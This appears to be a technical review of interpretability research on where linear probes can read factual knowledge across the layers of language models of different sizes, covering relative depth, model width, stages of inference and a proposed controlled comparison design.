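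Width also affects how well a linear probe can read facts from a model. The hidden states of Llama-2 have 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter one, so a probe on the larger model has twice as many weights to fit. This gives the probe an advantage even if the model represents facts no better. But a wider model also has more room to store facts. Smith and colleagues base their formula on superposition, the idea that a model stores more facts than it has dimensions, so that their directions overlap and interfere. The typical overlap between two random directions in N dimensions is about 1/√N, which is 0.022 for 2,048 dimensions and 0.011 for 8,192. Less interference would be an improvement in the model itself that makes facts easier to read.

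The number of labelled examples can change the size of the gap between models. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* fits probe error as a function of the number of labels times the square root of model size, so making the model four times larger has the same effect as doubling the labels. A comparison with few labels may therefore exaggerate the difference between two models whose probes would score about the same with many.

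Models released under one name may also have different training data. Llama 2 has no versions with 1 or 3 billion parameters, so Marín's three Llama models cannot all come from one generation. The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy of 0.85 may result from its training text or tokenizer as well as its size.

The known-versus-unknown probe had a lower AUC on a 31-billion-parameter Gemma than on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Aijaz and colleagues suggest that the larger model's knowledge is harder to read linearly before the model starts to answer. But the study covered only three models from two families, with different known facts for each, so model family or the choice of facts could explain the difference just as well.

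### Do facts become readable earlier in larger models?

Jin and colleagues report that, on tasks where probe accuracy rises steeply, larger models in a family tend to converge at smaller relative depths. The Qwen models were exceptions on two datasets, and on Coinflip the larger Qwen models converged later.

Their rule for convergence depends on the number of layers as well as the shape of the curve. Take a curve that climbs in a straight line from 0.5 at the first layer to 0.9 halfway through the network and then stays flat. In a 16-layer model, each step up adds 0.05, a change of at least 5.9%, so the first change below 3% comes at layer 9, a relative depth of 0.56. In an 80-layer model, each step adds only 0.01, a change of 2% or less, so the rule puts convergence at layer 1, a relative depth of 0.01, although the curve is still climbing.

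That calculation uses the first layer with a small change, as Jin and colleagues' reported figures apparently do. Their printed formula would put convergence at 0.94 in the smaller model and 0.99 in the larger one. Their real models differ less in depth (18 and 28 layers for Gemma, 32 and 40 for Llama 2), and real curves climb more steeply at first, so the distortion is smaller than in this example, but it still favours the result they report. Larger Qwen models do not always have more layers, since the 4-billion-parameter model has 40 and the 7-billion-parameter model has 32.

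Probe performance, however, peaked at similar relative depths across model sizes, both in Ravfogel and colleagues' T-REx test and for the truth probes in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. These results are compatible with Jin and colleagues', because performance in a larger model could plateau earlier and still peak at the same relative depth. The T-REx test also apparently probed only a few depths, so a shift of a tenth of the network's depth would probably go undetected.

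Marín's results do not settle the matter either, because the trend with size in the Llama family concerned the accuracy at the peak.

#### Results that point in other directions

*Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (Raja and Vats, 2025) reports that probes that distinguish sentiment, arithmetic and factual prompts peak deeper in the larger of two models. It places the peak in the middle layers of DistilGPT2 and the final layers of GPT-2 Medium. But it also gives DistilGPT2's peak as layers 5 to 6, and that model has only six layers, so its peak is also at or near the end. The peak has a higher layer number in GPT-2 Medium because that model has 24 layers, and the relative depth may hardly differ.

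In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes for hallucination worked best at 9% of depth in GPT-2 Small and 59% in GPT-2 XL. The Pythia models show no consistent trend with size, although the paper describes the best depth as varying systematically with scale. From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, the best layers were at 45%, 0%, 47% and 25% of depth, and the paper warns that the 0% may be an error in extracting the activations.

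*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports a third pattern, using probes that predicted whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. In Qwen 2.5, the probes peaked at relative depths of 0.96 and 0.97 in the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but at 0.021 and 0.031 (layers 1 and 2) in those with 14 and 32 billion. Information that is most readable so close to the input probably comes from the wording of the prompt rather than from knowledge the model recalls, so this result is weak evidence about facts. It conflicts with the stable peaks of the truth probes only if every label follows the same path through a model.

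Studies can also disagree because they probe different positions in the text. *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?* (2023) places most of LLaMA 2's factual knowledge in its upper layers, with the most in the last one, whereas the accuracy of Gurnee and Tegmark's probes levels off halfway through the same models. Gurnee and Tegmark probed the models at the name of a place or person, where the next word need not be a fact about that place or person. The other study used LAMA, a set of sentences with a missing word that the model has to supply, and an answer is likely to be easiest to detect just before the model has to produce it.

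After these corrections, there is little evidence that the peak for facts moves in either direction as models grow. It is more plausible that facts start to become accessible earlier in larger models. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* describes a phase in which the hidden states vary in unusually many independent directions and first become useful for other tasks. Across five models, an earlier start to this phase strongly predicted better language modelling. Better models are often larger, but this finding is about quality rather than size, and five models are too few to separate the two.

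### Sudden improvements on exam questions

A 2026 master's thesis compared the start, the peak and the centre of mass on the same tasks. It concerns sudden improvements, in which accuracy on a task stays low as the models in a family get larger and then jumps from one size to the next. The author measured accuracy on 65 tasks in each of eight families of open-weight, decoder-only models, and used a jump detector to sort the results into strong, weak and smooth cases. The author then trained linear probes on every layer of 37 models, using 27 MMLU subtasks that all eight families shared (216 combinations of family and subtask).

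For each model and subtask, the thesis reports the total probe accuracy above chance across the layers, the relative depth at which decoding begins and persists, and the depths of the peak and the centre of mass. It also reports whether these measures changed at the same increase in model size as the models' answers.

In the strong cases, information became decodable at a smaller relative depth after the jump, but the peak and centre of mass moved deeper. Changes in the probe results also lined up more clearly with the jump in the answers than in the other cases. Smooth improvements sometimes came with a readable signal in a few layers or near the input, but not with the broad signal in late layers. The strength of the relationship varied between model families.

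An earlier start and a later peak are compatible because a curve can widen in both directions. These invented profiles give a probe's accuracy above chance before and after a jump:

| Relative depth | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Larger model | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Accuracy first reaches 0.05 above chance at a relative depth of 0.4 in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger one. The peak moves from 0.4 to 0.8, and the centre of mass from 0.47 to 0.73. The information is more readable at every depth in the larger model, and the late layers gain most, so these shifts don't show information moving from early layers to late ones.

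The larger model could show this pattern even if it processes knowledge in the same way as the smaller one. Its higher accuracy curve crosses any fixed threshold at an earlier layer, which is enough to produce the earlier start. The late gain may come from the probes detecting the model's chosen answer. If the probes predict the correct option from the end of the question, they must do well in the last layers of any model that answers correctly, because the model chooses its answer from the final hidden state. In a model that guesses, those layers contain little more than the guess.

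The curves from before a jump may also be too flat to have a meaningful peak. Noise would scatter their peaks across the whole network, with an average near the middle, so if a real signal then appeared in the late layers, the peak would seem to have moved deeper. MMLU scores can also jump because a model has learned to answer with a letter, without learning more facts. Probing the same facts at the subject's name, before any question, would show whether the facts themselves become accessible earlier or only the answers to exam questions do.

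### Stages of inference

It would be right to compare models by relative depth if they all went through the same stages in the same proportions. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) propose four such stages, based on 16 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi families. They deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in the GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models mostly kept their original predictions after changes to middle layers, but deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model.

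| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join the pieces of words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Work out meanings in context | Probes improve, but logit-lens predictions remain uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn those meanings into possible next tokens | Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become common |
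| Residual sharpening | Rule out unlikely tokens | Neurons that lower scores become more common than those that raise them |

The third stage starts around the middle of the network. The neurons that raise scores are most common at about 85% of depth and become rarer in the last tenth, where the fourth stage begins. In one test of the fourth stage, Lad and colleagues repeated each layer in a block of five. The model's predictions became more certain when the block came from the second half of the network.

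The account fits the results of probes and lenses on facts, since a probe can succeed in the second stage and a lens only from the third. But Lad and colleagues used their own second-stage probe to test word meanings, such as whether "bank" has the same sense in two sentences. For facts, they rely on earlier studies, including causal tracing. They say that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that several stages can overlap in one layer, and that individual tokens may follow different paths. The largest model they studied has 6.9 billion parameters.

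#### New steps or the same steps spread out

If a larger model used its extra layers for new kinds of processing, some of its layers should have no counterpart in a smaller model. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this by training a linear map f from every layer m of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer l of Qwen 2.5 14B. They measured the error as

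‖h_l(14B) − f(h_m(1.5B))‖ / ‖h_l(14B)‖

Each layer of the larger model best matched the layer at about the same relative depth in the smaller one. Layer 14 of a 28-layer model, for example, would correspond to about layer 24 of a 48-layer model. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model is a "stretched out" version of the smaller one, performing the same computation in smaller steps.

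The experiment supports using relative depth to compare layers across models, but it tested only one pair of models from one company. The map's prediction error also depends mostly on the largest components of the hidden state, and in some Qwen models a few directions account for nearly all the variation. A map could therefore predict the 14-billion-parameter model's states well and still miss the directions that encode a rare fact, which the smaller model may not encode at all.

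Other work is consistent with this. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the share of layers a model uses effectively stays roughly constant as models grow. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) attributes the way loss falls with depth to most layers being alike. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) finds that corresponding layers in models from different companies often represent the same texts as most alike. The depths of these layers match only roughly. In one example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, at a relative depth of 0.31, resembles layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, at 0.48.

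Csordás and colleagues also examined how Llama 3.1 70B uses its 80 layers. Layers in the second half changed the residual stream much less than those in the first. Except for a few layers at the very top, skipping one of these later layers for earlier tokens had almost no effect on predictions for later tokens. If this holds for factual prompts, a fact that becomes more readable at "Beats Music" in the second half of the network comes too late to improve the prediction at "by". This remains to be tested, because most of these experiments used ten school mathematics problems. On questions that require several facts, they found no sign that the model used deeper layers when more steps were needed.

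Larger models do not always just stretch the same processing over more layers. The blog post *I have been poking around with LLMs, and I found some results* describes two separate peaks in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, at layers 12–16 and 25–33, for representations of relations and analogies between items in the prompt. Qwen-2.5-72B, which also has 80 layers, showed the same pattern. Stretching a single-peaked curve over more layers would not produce a second peak. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics, later steps of a calculation used deeper layers. Transformers can therefore use extra depth for extra steps, even if ordinary pretraining rarely leads them to.

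### A fair comparison

A comparison that isolates size would hold the facts, the training text and the probe constant:

1. Use one family whose models learned from the same text. The Pythia models did, and some pairs also have equal depth: the versions with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters both have 24 layers, and those with 2.8 and 6.9 billion both have 32. Within a pair, relative depth and absolute layer are the same, so any difference comes from width.
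2. Ask every model about every fact in several wordings, and keep only the facts that all of them know.
3. Use the same sentences, token position, number of labels and split between training and test subjects for every model.
4. Fit a new probe at each layer of each model. Sawmya and colleagues' jump between 160 and 410 million parameters shows the risk of applying one model's directions to another.
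5. Score the probes twice, once on the full hidden states and once after a random projection to the width of the smallest model.
6. Plot whole curves against both relative depth and absolute layer, with each curve scaled to its own maximum.

Larger models spread the same process over more layers if their probe accuracy curves match those of smaller models at the same relative depth. If the curves instead match at the same absolute layer, recall takes a fixed number of layers regardless of model size.

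Restricting a test to facts that every model knows will leave mostly famous ones, because the smallest model limits the set. The rarer facts that a larger model knows may show a different pattern of linear accessibility across layers. In Merullo and colleagues' study, relations needed about four times as many co-occurrences in OLMo-1B as in OLMo-7B before they reliably had good linear maps. Model size may matter most for facts between these two thresholds, which a test restricted to shared facts could miss. Comparing shared facts with those that only the larger model knows would show any difference within that model.

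The fifth condition needs two scores because a random projection removes both effects of width. It gives the probes equal numbers of weights, but it also compresses the larger model's facts into fewer dimensions, which adds interference. An advantage that survives the projection therefore does not come from width alone, while one that disappears could have come from either the probe's extra weights or the model's extra dimensions.

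Deeper models also have more layers to choose a peak from, which can inflate the peak. *Character Information in Language Models* avoids this by probing twelve evenly spaced layers in every model. In that paper, the small inflation from picking the best layer did not consistently grow with depth, so this problem is probably minor compared with differences in the facts models know and in their width.

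### How far the evidence reaches

Studies of models' answers have covered much larger models than studies of their layers. Smith and colleagues scored several closed models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the open DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and achieved the highest recall quality, 0.847. In the studies of layers, Gurnee and Tegmark's largest model had 70 billion parameters, and the largest in Marinescu and colleagues' medical study had about 120 billion. The closed models may be larger still, but their developers do not publish parameter counts or give outsiders access to the hidden states.

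Comparing Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48, gives little basis for predicting where a fact becomes linearly readable in DeepSeek V4 Pro, a larger model with open weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 61 layers, so little of its extra size comes from added depth. Like many recent models, it is also a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.
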